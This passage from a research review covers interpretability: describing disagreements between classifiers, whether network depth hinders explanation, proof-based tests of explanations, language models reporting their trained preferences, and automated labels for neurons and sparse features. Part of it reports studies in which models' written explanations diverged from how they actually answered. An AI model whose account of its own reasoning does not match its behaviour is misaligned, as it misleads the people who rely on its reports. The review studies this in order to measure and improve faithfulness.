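Three tasks show the opposite pattern. On car evaluation, nursery applications and tic-tac-toe, the own-sample scores were 0.53 to 0.55, barely above chance, yet simulatability was 0.66 to 0.73. A description that is almost useless for the samples it summarises seems unlikely to be informative about other inputs. As with VERBA, the predictor's own guesses about borderline inputs may have raised simulatability, and the paper doesn't include a run without descriptions. For the banknote task, the appendix also mistakenly prints the same ten samples as both disagreements and agreements. A predictor that answered consistently would get exactly half of those right, but the reported own-sample score is 0.84.

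A simulatability of 0.72 is less useful in practice than it sounds, because two models rarely disagree on half of real inputs. Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs, and the predictor is right on 72% of the disagreements and 72% of the agreements. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would flag 72 of the 100 disagreements but also 252 of the 900 agreements, so only 22% of the inputs it flagged would be real disagreements.

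Ten people, all studying computer science at undergraduate level or above, also used SLED's descriptions to predict agreement and were right 63.5% of the time. Unlike Hase and Bansal's study of students, this one did not measure how well participants could predict without a description. The participants rated the descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness.

The most useful missing comparison is between SLED and a method that uses real inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Anyone with unlabelled inputs can run both classifiers on them and give the explainer the ones on which they differ. If this worked as well as SLED, the gradient search would be worthwhile only when real inputs are scarce.

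### Keeping the search close to real data

Malladi and colleagues also ran the tabular search without the distance term. The average own-sample score fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and simulatability fell from 0.72 to 0.52. On the rice task, which is to tell two varieties apart by grain shape, the descriptions still scored 0.92 on their own samples but only 0.53 on real grains. The explainer described the models' disagreements on the synthetic grains well, but those grains did not resemble real ones.

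The distance term is only a rough safeguard against unrealistic inputs. One synthetic person in the income task is a divorced woman listed as a husband, and as never having worked but working 46 hours a week in transport. The distance calculation normally requires estimating how the features vary together, and ten real inputs are too few to do that for ten or more features. Several tasks have that many, and the paper doesn't explain how it deals with this.

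Searching for inputs on which two classifiers disagree is harder with deep networks because their inputs are so large. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and few combinations of those numbers form a recognisable image. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, note that when earlier researchers adjusted pixels directly to divide two robust classifiers (ones trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image), people often could not recognise the resulting images. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs to an image generator, which limited the search to images the generator could produce. The 60 participants mostly agreed about what these images showed. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 85–87% of the time.

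The researchers chose the disagreements in advance, for example by asking for an image that one classifier would classify as a lion and another as a container ship. Eight attempts at each combination of models and classes produced 991 of the 1,008 images they wanted. If researchers can make two deep networks disagree in almost any way they choose, finding a disagreement reveals little about how often it happens. A description based on such images could be accurate about them and still miss the differences that matter in use. SLED does not choose the classes, but it also does not measure how common the disagreements it finds are.

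Reznik and colleagues' search needs only the classifiers' outputs, whereas SLED needs gradients and so cannot be used on decision trees or any model available only through an online service.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) guided the image generator Stable Diffusion towards pictures that one deep classifier confidently placed in a class and another did not. One of the classifiers was based on CLIP, a network that compares an image with the text of each class name. It mistook waffles for waffle irons, stone bridges for steel arch bridges, and spoons on wooden tables for wooden spoons. The researchers then retrieved real photographs of the same things from a public collection and found the same errors.

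Augustin and colleagues propose that the two classifiers disagree because the CLIP classifier responds to parts of a class name. So a difference between two deep networks can be simple to describe, at least when it has a simple cause. However, they wrote that description themselves and did not test whether it predicts the classifier's behaviour on other classes. They also expect that some groups of images that cause failures cannot be described in words.

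### Why the baselines score at or below chance

None of the three tabular baselines was designed to compare models. To use LIME and Anchors, Malladi and colleagues trained a third classifier to predict whether the two models would agree, then applied each method to that classifier. Any mistakes the classifier made would carry over into the explanations. LIME's explanations are also local, and its score of 0.50 suggests that they did not help the predictor.

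For MaNtLE, they generated a separate description of each model and joined the two. The predictor had to work out what each model would do and compare the answers, so a mistake about either model could spoil the prediction. Menon and colleagues had trained MaNtLE on about 200,000 artificial tasks with known descriptions, and it is given only 10 to 12 examples of a model's behaviour. Its descriptions are not very accurate even for one model. In their tests on income, reoffending and travel insurance, the best variant averaged about 72% on the examples it was given and 55% on unseen ones. That variant generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best fits the examples, which raises the first figure but not necessarily the second.

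The score of 0.31 for Anchors probably reflects the test more than the rules, though Malladi and colleagues do not explain it. With only two possible answers, a predictor that reversed every one of them would score 0.69, almost as high as SLED, and the rules are unlikely to have been so consistently backwards. Anchors searches for rules that are very reliable where they apply, but they often apply to few inputs. If the evaluation counted inputs that no rule covered as wrong answers, the score would fall well below one half.

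### Whether SLED does worse on deeper models

The tabular experiments covered linear regression, logistic regression, a perceptron and a deep perceptron. The text experiments covered five BERT-type transformers and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The BERT-type models range from 6 layers in DistilBERT to 24 in BERT-large. But every published score is an average over different pairs of models, and the appendix does not break the scores down by model type.

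The fall in simulatability from 0.72 on tables to 0.67 on text is weak evidence about the effect of depth. The text classifiers are deeper, but they also perform different tasks, and their descriptions depend on the affine map and the sentence lookup. Any of these differences could explain the drop. The scores also vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.13 for the tables and 0.16 for the text. Comparing shallow and deep perceptrons on the same tabular tasks would remove most of these complications, and Malladi and colleagues may already have the data to do it.

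Menon and colleagues separate their results by model type. On unseen examples, MaNtLE's best variant averaged 56% for logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks, and 53% for boosted trees, which combine many small trees. These scores are too close to chance to show much of an effect of model type, even if there were one.

Averaging over pairs of classifiers can hide large differences from pair to pair, but Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) reported results for individual pairs. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, they built a pair of small decision trees to imitate each pair of classifiers, and used the trees to derive rules for where the classifiers differ. The table shows their results on four datasets that the SLED study also used, converted to accuracy on an even mix of agreements and disagreements, the scale used for SLED's simulatability.

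| Dataset | Haldar, higher-scoring pair | Haldar, lower-scoring pair | SLED, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Bank marketing | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| MAGIC telescope | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the classifiers differ and Haldar and colleagues used far more data than SLED's ten real inputs. Scores also differ notably between pairs on the same dataset. On Adult income, the higher-scoring pair was a neural network and a set of boosted trees, which disagreed on 20% of people. The lower-scoring pair was a neural network and a single decision tree, a simpler model, and they disagreed on only 8%.

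Some disagreements are hard to predict even when the predictor doesn't have to be readable. Haldar and colleagues also trained boosted trees to predict disagreements directly. On a home-loan dataset, these scored only 0.14 and 0.05, where 1 means finding every disagreement with no false alarms. An explainer with 60 samples is unlikely to find a pattern there that a flexible model with far more data could not.

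Such failures may occur partly because the disagreements are scattered. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. One forest was trained on original data and the other on a set that included altered data, and rules were then fitted to their disagreements. On a dataset about electricity prices, adding a fixed amount to some features produced concentrated disagreements. About eight rules found 82% of them, and 86% of the cases the rules flagged were real disagreements. When the alteration shuffled feature values instead, 550 rules found only 51% of the disagreements, and 55% of the flagged cases were real. These scores imply that the shuffled pair disagreed on roughly 45% of inputs, so flagging cases at random would have been right almost as often.

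Both comparisons involved the same kind of nonlinear model, so model type cannot explain why eight rules were enough for one and 550 were not enough for the other. A fair test of depth would need pairs of shallow and deep models whose disagreements are similarly common and similarly concentrated. Haldar and colleagues considered the problem still open for images and language, because rules about individual pixels or embedding values would mean nothing to a reader. SLED's sentences avoid that difficulty, but only if the classifiers actually disagree about the sentences the explainer works from.

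## Whether depth itself makes a model harder to describe

The experiments on pairs of classifiers do not isolate the effect of depth. Doda and colleagues' scores show no clear order by model type, and Malladi and colleagues averaged over shallow and deep models. Researchers can also approach the question mathematically, but they must then distinguish the functions a deep network could compute with well-chosen weights from the functions that training produces. They have also tested the question directly by teaching a deep network a rule they already know and asking the network to explain itself.

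### A thousand pieces and a two-sentence description

Many networks use ReLU units, which take a weighted sum of their inputs, turn it into zero if it is negative, and leave it unchanged if it is positive. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function within each one. Researchers often count these linear regions to measure how complex a network is.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows how quickly depth can multiply them. The construction starts with a tent-shaped function of a number *x* between 0 and 1:

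*f*(*x*) = 2*x* if *x* ≤ 1/2, and 2(1 − *x*) if *x* > 1/2.

This function has two linear pieces, and three ReLU units can compute it. A second copy can take the first copy's output as its input. As *x* goes from 0 to 1/2, *f*(*x*) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As *x* goes from 1/2 to 1, *f*(*x*) falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. Two copies therefore give four pieces, and *k* copies give 2^*k*. Ten copies use 30 units and give 1,024 pieces, while twenty copies use 60 units and give more than a million.

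In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so 1,024 pieces require at least 1,023 units. Telgarsky's earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows more generally that adding two functions with *k* and *l* pieces gives at most *k* + *l* pieces, but feeding one into the other can give *k* × *l*.

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem shows a gap between what deep and shallow networks can compute. In one instance, a network with 2,008 layers and 3,012 units computes a function with outputs between 0 and 1, and every ReLU network with at most 10 layers and 1,024 units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. The same bound holds for any decision tree with 2^1000 nodes. VERBA's most accurate descriptions came from printed tree rules, but a tree that imitated this network would be too large to print.

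Yet the function built from ten tents is easy to describe. Each tent doubles a number that is at most one half, and subtracts a larger number from 1 before doubling the result. The function repeats this step ten times. Starting from 0.3, the first three steps give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and a reader can work out the rest by hand. The description is short because every copy of the tent uses the same few weights. A list of ranges, the format that VERBA's prompt specified, would need 1,024 entries.

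Another short description is to multiply the number by 512, drop the whole-number part and apply the tent once. This gives exactly the same outputs as the network, but it does not accurately describe the mechanism that produces them.

A short description exists, but an explainer might not find it. With 60 sampled inputs, as in SLED, most of the 1,024 pieces would contain no sample, and the outputs would look random. Even if the explainer did find it, a predictor might not be able to use it. Each step doubles any error, so after ten steps an input that is off by 0.001 can give almost any output. A predictor that rounded its numbers would score badly even with a perfect description.

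How briefly a network can be described depends on whether its pieces follow a pattern, not just on how many it has. A network with one hidden layer that has memorised 100 random numbers has only about 100 pieces, but hardly any description of it would be shorter than the list of numbers.

### Questions that are hard to answer about a network

Checking whether a description is true can also be hard, even when the description is short. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how the work needed to answer precise questions about a decision grows with the size of the model. The models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant might ask whether changing at most three facts would reverse the decision.

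| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* features reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Does any set of at most *k* features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

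"Fast" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. They also think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P-complete problems are the counting version of NP problems, where the task is to count the solutions instead of deciding whether one exists.

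It is easier to determine whether changing *k* features can reverse a decision in a linear model than in a multilayer perceptron. In a linear model, each feature contributes separately to the total, so one can rank the features by how strongly they support the current decision and change the top *k*. If that doesn't reverse the decision, changing any other *k* features won't either. In a multilayer perceptron, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so the ranking can miss the right combination. Trying every set of five features out of 100 would mean checking more than 75 million sets.

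Neither trees nor linear models are simpler overall. Counting is easy for trees, but finding the smallest set of decisive features can be hard. For linear models, finding that set is easy and exact counting is hard, though a fast method can approximate the count to any desired relative accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for multilayer perceptrons.

All of these problems are already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the table does not separate shallow networks from deep ones. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory, which measures how the work grows with the rest of the problem when the number of permitted changes, *k*, is small. Assuming that the theory's classes of difficulty are distinct, finding a minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This is the *t* = 1 case of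 a general result that separates networks with 3*t* + 3 layers from networks with 9*t* + 27. Because the gap is wide, the result does not show that a 24-layer network is harder than a 6-layer one. It also requires weights with few digits.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case results. The hardness proofs construct networks that encode difficult puzzles, such as finding a small set of points that touches every line in a diagram. A network trained on loan applications probably doesn't encode such a puzzle. The results rule out a fast method that is right about every network, but not one that is right about nearly all the networks people train.

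The questions also have to be answered with certainty. Running a network on 10,000 random applications estimates its approval rate to within about one percentage point, however deep the network is. But the same sample cannot distinguish a type of application that the network never approves from one that it approves once in a million cases. So checking what a network usually does takes little computation at any depth, while checking what it always or never does can take a great deal, even for a shallow network. This difference matters most for descriptions meant to rule out rare behaviour.

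### What training produces

The tent function shows that depth can create a huge number of linear regions, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that ordinary networks have far fewer. They proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially with depth. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy, the number of regions along a line began at about one per unit and stayed within a small factor of that throughout training.

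They also took a network that computes a sawtooth like Telgarsky's and added a little random noise to its weights. Most of the teeth disappeared. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) had pointed out that a network with many linear regions keeps them if the changes to its weights are small enough. Such networks therefore make up some share of the possible weight settings, but it may be tiny.

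In a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick tried to make training produce more regions by replacing some of the digit labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorise. With three layers of 32 units, their theory predicts about 96 regions along a line, and the count stayed close to that. Telgarsky's 2015 bound would allow a unit in the third layer up to 262,144 pieces. They also had the same network memorise random labels for points on a plane. The predicted number of regions was 4,608, and training raised it by no more than a small factor. The count depended mainly on the number of units, and arranging them in more layers made little difference.

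*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) suggests why training rarely finds sawtooth functions. If the tent's peak is at 1/2 or lower, its output reaches only the rising half of the next copy, which produces a single smaller tent. To keep all the teeth, the weights must stretch the output back to full height at every layer. Measured by the size of its weights instead of its number of units, a network that computes the sawtooth must grow exponentially with the number of copies, whatever its depth. Training that keeps weights small would presumably avoid such functions.

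The experiments used small, fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for some other designs but had not worked out the details. Even without depth, the number of regions can be enormous. With ten inputs instead of two, the formula gives more than ten trillion regions for one layer of 96 units. Large networks can therefore be complex even though arranging the same number of units in several layers instead of one adds little complexity. Most of those regions may also lie far from any realistic input, so *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how densely regions are packed near the data.

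### Explanations that support a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test a particular explanation, which region counts do not do. Researchers use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for the model, without needing a predictor or a grader. The more faithful the explanation, the higher the accuracy that a short proof should be able to guarantee.

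Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models had a single attention layer and averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their weights showed a simple mechanism in which a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, so it matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in about 0.01% of inputs.

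Without an explanation, proving a model's accuracy requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This becomes impossible for larger models, because each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. A proof based on the explanation checks only the parts of the computation that the explanation covers and assumes the worst possible values for the rest. If the explanation has captured what matters, even those values change few answers, and the guaranteed accuracy stays high.

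| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the model into paths cuts the work needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the explanation of how the model attends and copies shortens the proof further, but lowers the guarantee to 70%. The description "attend to the largest number and copy it" is almost always right, but it leaves out small components of the weights that a proof has to account for.

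A low guarantee can also reflect a clumsy proof, since one algebraic refinement doubled the guarantee. But there is some evidence that faithfulness also affects the guarantee. Some proofs treat the attention scores as if they followed a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose scores were closer to that pattern.

One problem with the proofs could get worse with depth. Several matrices together determine how much attention each number gets. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product of these matrices, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately, each error was also small, but they could not show how the errors combined. They had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee trivial.

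Suppose that 100 components each shift a result by 1%. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10%. If nobody can show that they are unrelated, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 100%. Later components may also magnify earlier shifts, so the worst-case total can grow faster than the number of components.

Deeper networks have more components in sequence, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If so, a complete explanation of a deep network could be long even when the main mechanism is simple. This difficulty applies to worst-case guarantees. A description that only has to be right on most ordinary inputs does not need to rule out the worst combination of errors, and Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about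 typical cases. Their evidence comes from one-layer models on a toy task, and they left larger models, including ones with perceptron layers, to future work.

### Networks taught a known rule

Depth alone does not make accurate explanations impossible. Researchers can train a deep network to follow a simple rule, and its behaviour is then easy to explain.

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) fine-tuned five language models, including Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, to imitate three simple classifiers. The first was a logistic regression with eight inputs and random weights. The second was a random decision tree that applied up to seven tests to two numbers. The third was a handmade decision tree for approving mortgages, with its tests written as English sentences. The researchers trained each language model on 2,000 inputs and tested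 it on 200 new ones.

The models learned to respond to "ANSWER" with only the class, and to "EXPLAIN" with the calculation step by step, ending with a class. For the regression, this meant multiplying each input by its weight and keeping a running total. The models produced the answer and the explanation separately, so neither could influence the other. In some runs, a model first wrote a short code recording the outcome of each test, such as "1,0,0,0,1", and then used it for both responses.

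The table averages the five models, for runs in which one model learned both commands.

| Classifier | Code first? | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 53.3% | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Depth-7 tree | No | 48.4% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Depth-7 tree | Yes | 80.3% | 80.2% | 99.9% |
| Mortgage tree | No | 84.0% | 97.1% | 84.1% |
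| Mortgage tree | Yes | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

An explanation counted as correct if it ended in the right class. Without the code, the explanations of the regression and the depth-7 tree were almost always correct, but the answers were about as accurate as a coin toss. The models had learned the rules well enough to apply them in writing, one step at a time, but could not apply them when they had to give the class immediately. Someone who read only the explanations would miss this failure, because the explanations described the rule accurately but not what the model did when it answered.

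For the depth-7 tree, writing the code first made the explanations more faithful but lowered their accuracy by 18 points. Accuracy fell because the code was less detailed than a full explanation and the models made mistakes in it, but the explanations contained the same mistakes as the answers. When Cahlik and colleagues changed entries in the code written by Llama 3 8B, almost all the changes carried over to both the answer and the explanation. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone because it shows that both responses depended on the code, although it does not show how the network produced the code.

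The study varied the depth of the rule but not the depth of the network. In Llama's codes for the depth-7 tree, 99.5% of the entries for the first test were correct, compared with 89.5% for the fifth and 74.5% for the seventh. Mistral 7B also tended to become less accurate as the trees got deeper. Yet with the code, answers and explanations agreed almost perfectly at every tree depth, so the explanations did not become less faithful as the rules got longer.

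### Reports of randomly chosen preferences

Cahlik and colleagues trained their models on examples of correct explanations. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues instead tested whether a model can report a rule after training only on decisions made with it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, using weights the researchers picked at random between −100 and 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character and never mentioned the weights.

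The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and these reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the models before training correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result.

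The reports were informative but far from precise. A correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. Further training on examples of correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

In each of these situations, GPT-4o, despite its size, followed a rule that five numbers describe fairly well. A deep network's behaviour can therefore be simple within a narrow area, and the network can state part of the rule. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether it does so by examining its own computation. They note that the fine-tuning may instead have given the models a tendency to state the right weights without such an examination.

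In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue that the reports may reflect stored knowledge about the model rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. They also re-examine earlier work in which language models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers with access only to the input text did at least as well, so the models could have predicted the labels correctly without any information about their activations. Plunkett and colleagues' use of random weights rules out that kind of shortcut, but it does not show what connects the report to the decision.

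Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that connection inside the network. They call a report grounded if the process it describes causes it, so an accurate report may not be grounded. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended and actual weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the random weights, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models' reports became negatively correlated with their choices. The largest model is also deeper than the 14-billion one, so depth did not prevent accurate reports here, though the largest is bigger in other ways too.

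In a separate run with the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices:

| Training checkpoint | Choices against intended weights | Reports against actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The two versions made similar choices, but only the later one described them well. Someone who saw only the choices could hardly have told which version's reports to trust.

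To compare the versions' internals, Atkinson and colleagues taught each version the preferences of new characters by training small add-on sets of weights. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

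This is evidence that the accurate reports drew partly on the same stored preferences as the choices, though 0.34 means that much of the two computations still differed. It also suggests one way depth can matter. If training stores a rule too late in the network, the parts that put it into words may not have access to it. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and could not report its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

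## Descriptions of neurons, features and circuits inside deep networks

Researchers have used language models to describe a network's individual parts, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. Each part belongs to a known layer, so researchers can check whether the descriptions become less accurate deeper in the network. They cannot do this with a model's report on its own preferences, because that report concerns the whole network.

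### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

A neuron here is one unit in a transformer's perceptron layers, and its activation at each token is a single number. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

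1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 in which the neuron reaches its highest activations.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the activation at each token, and ask for a short label for what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and a text without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

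GPT-4 therefore both writes the labels and predicts activations from them. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 of 48 was 0.147. For a neuron with that score, GPT-4's predictions account for about 2% of the variation in activation.

Scores fell from earlier layers to later ones, and fell steeply when the researchers labelled neurons in larger models. OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be connected, since later layers may be harder to explain. Taken alone, these results look like good evidence that depth makes a network harder to describe.

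In another experiment, Bills and colleagues looked for weighted combinations of layer 10 neurons that were easy to label. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activations, adjusted the weights to improve the match, and repeated the process. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, almost five times as high as single neurons in the same layer. This points to a different cause for the low scores in that layer, which resulted largely from describing neurons one at a time. However, GPT-2 XL may not use these combinations, since they were optimised to score well.

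Neurons are poor units of explanation because many are active in several unrelated contexts, and a short label can cover only some of those contexts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to separate a neuron's meanings. On three open models, its explanations matched the activations better than labels written in a single pass.

### High scores for inaccurate labels

A label can score highly and still be wrong about much of what a neuron does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The label fits the first five, which all contain "2000". Only a text containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one text in 1,000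 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

To look for such mistakes, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed words that fit the label, and the researchers checked whether those words activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

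On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels were still far better than randomly assigned ones, which had essentially no overlap with the activations.

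Some errors depend on how one reads the label. More than 30% of the labels in the full set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where "related food items" could mean all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. Suppose a group of neurons carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the researchers replace those neurons' activations with the ones from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their labels. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of random ones. The labels did somewhat better for numbers.

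Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the network contained the information but the labels did not reliably show where. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Bills and colleagues had devised their own causal score, which replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures the effect on the model's output. It required a lot of computation, so they relied mostly on the correlation.

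### Whether sparse features have better labels

Sparse autoencoder features offer an alternative to neurons, since each feature is supposed to have one meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper way to label and score these features. Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 short excerpts in which a feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a label.

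The predictor is then tested in two ways. In the first test, it uses the label to classify whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In the second, it is given excerpts with certain words marked and classifies whether those are the words on which the feature is active. Half of the excerpts are correct examples, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The correct examples range from the feature's weakest activations to its strongest.

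The table shows median accuracy. To make the neurons more comparable to sparse features, Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active.

| Parts labelled | Whole excerpts | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 74% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 59% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 83% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 53% | 55% |
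| Random labels | 51% | 51% |

Feature labels were clearly better than neuron labels, and the neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B were barely better than random ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human labellers scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, so a weak explainer is probably not the only cause of the remaining errors.

The choice of excerpts also affects how well a label scores. When the explainer received only the excerpts with the strongest activations for one Gemma feature, it labeled the feature as representing a buffer, something that separates or protects. This label scored 80% on marked words. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 95%. The feature apparently responds to the spelling as well as the meaning. For another feature, the strongest activations gave a better label, about food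 and leftovers, which scored 89%. The full range gave a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 57%.

Texts written to fit a label can also reveal errors in the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts generated from that label did not activate it at all. The feature responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose these examples to show where their explainer does better, so the examples do not show how common such mistakes are.

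Like SLED's test, this one uses equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which makes the labels look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of texts. If a feature is active in 0.1% of excerpts, and a predictor correctly classifies 74% of both the active and the inactive ones, only about one in 350 of the excerpts it flags would be active. The true precision is probably higher, because accuracy was lowest on weak activations, which suggests that many of the errors are missed activations.

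Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its activating texts. When they scored descriptions of the effects of strengthening a feature, features with poor ordinary labels did slightly better on average. So a low label score can mean that the explainer was given the feature's activating texts when its effects would have been easier to describe.

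### Accuracy by layer and model size

The decline with depth that Bills and colleagues found is less clear for sparse features. Atkinson and Feucht review SASC, a method that labelled sparse features in the older model BERT and scored lower in later layers. SASC was reasonably capable, finding 88% of the right descriptions for artificial units with known behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, however, Paulo and colleagues found that label scores were lowest in the earliest layers and about constant after that. Descriptions of what a feature does to the output improved in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

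In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) labelled sparse features in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that scores rose with model size, whereas the 2023 scores for neurons fell steeply. This suggests that the fall was specific to neurons, but it does not prove that large models have become easier to describe, because the tests and units differ from those of 2023. The rise is also hard to interpret because scores rose with size in untrained networks too.

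### Good labels for an untrained network

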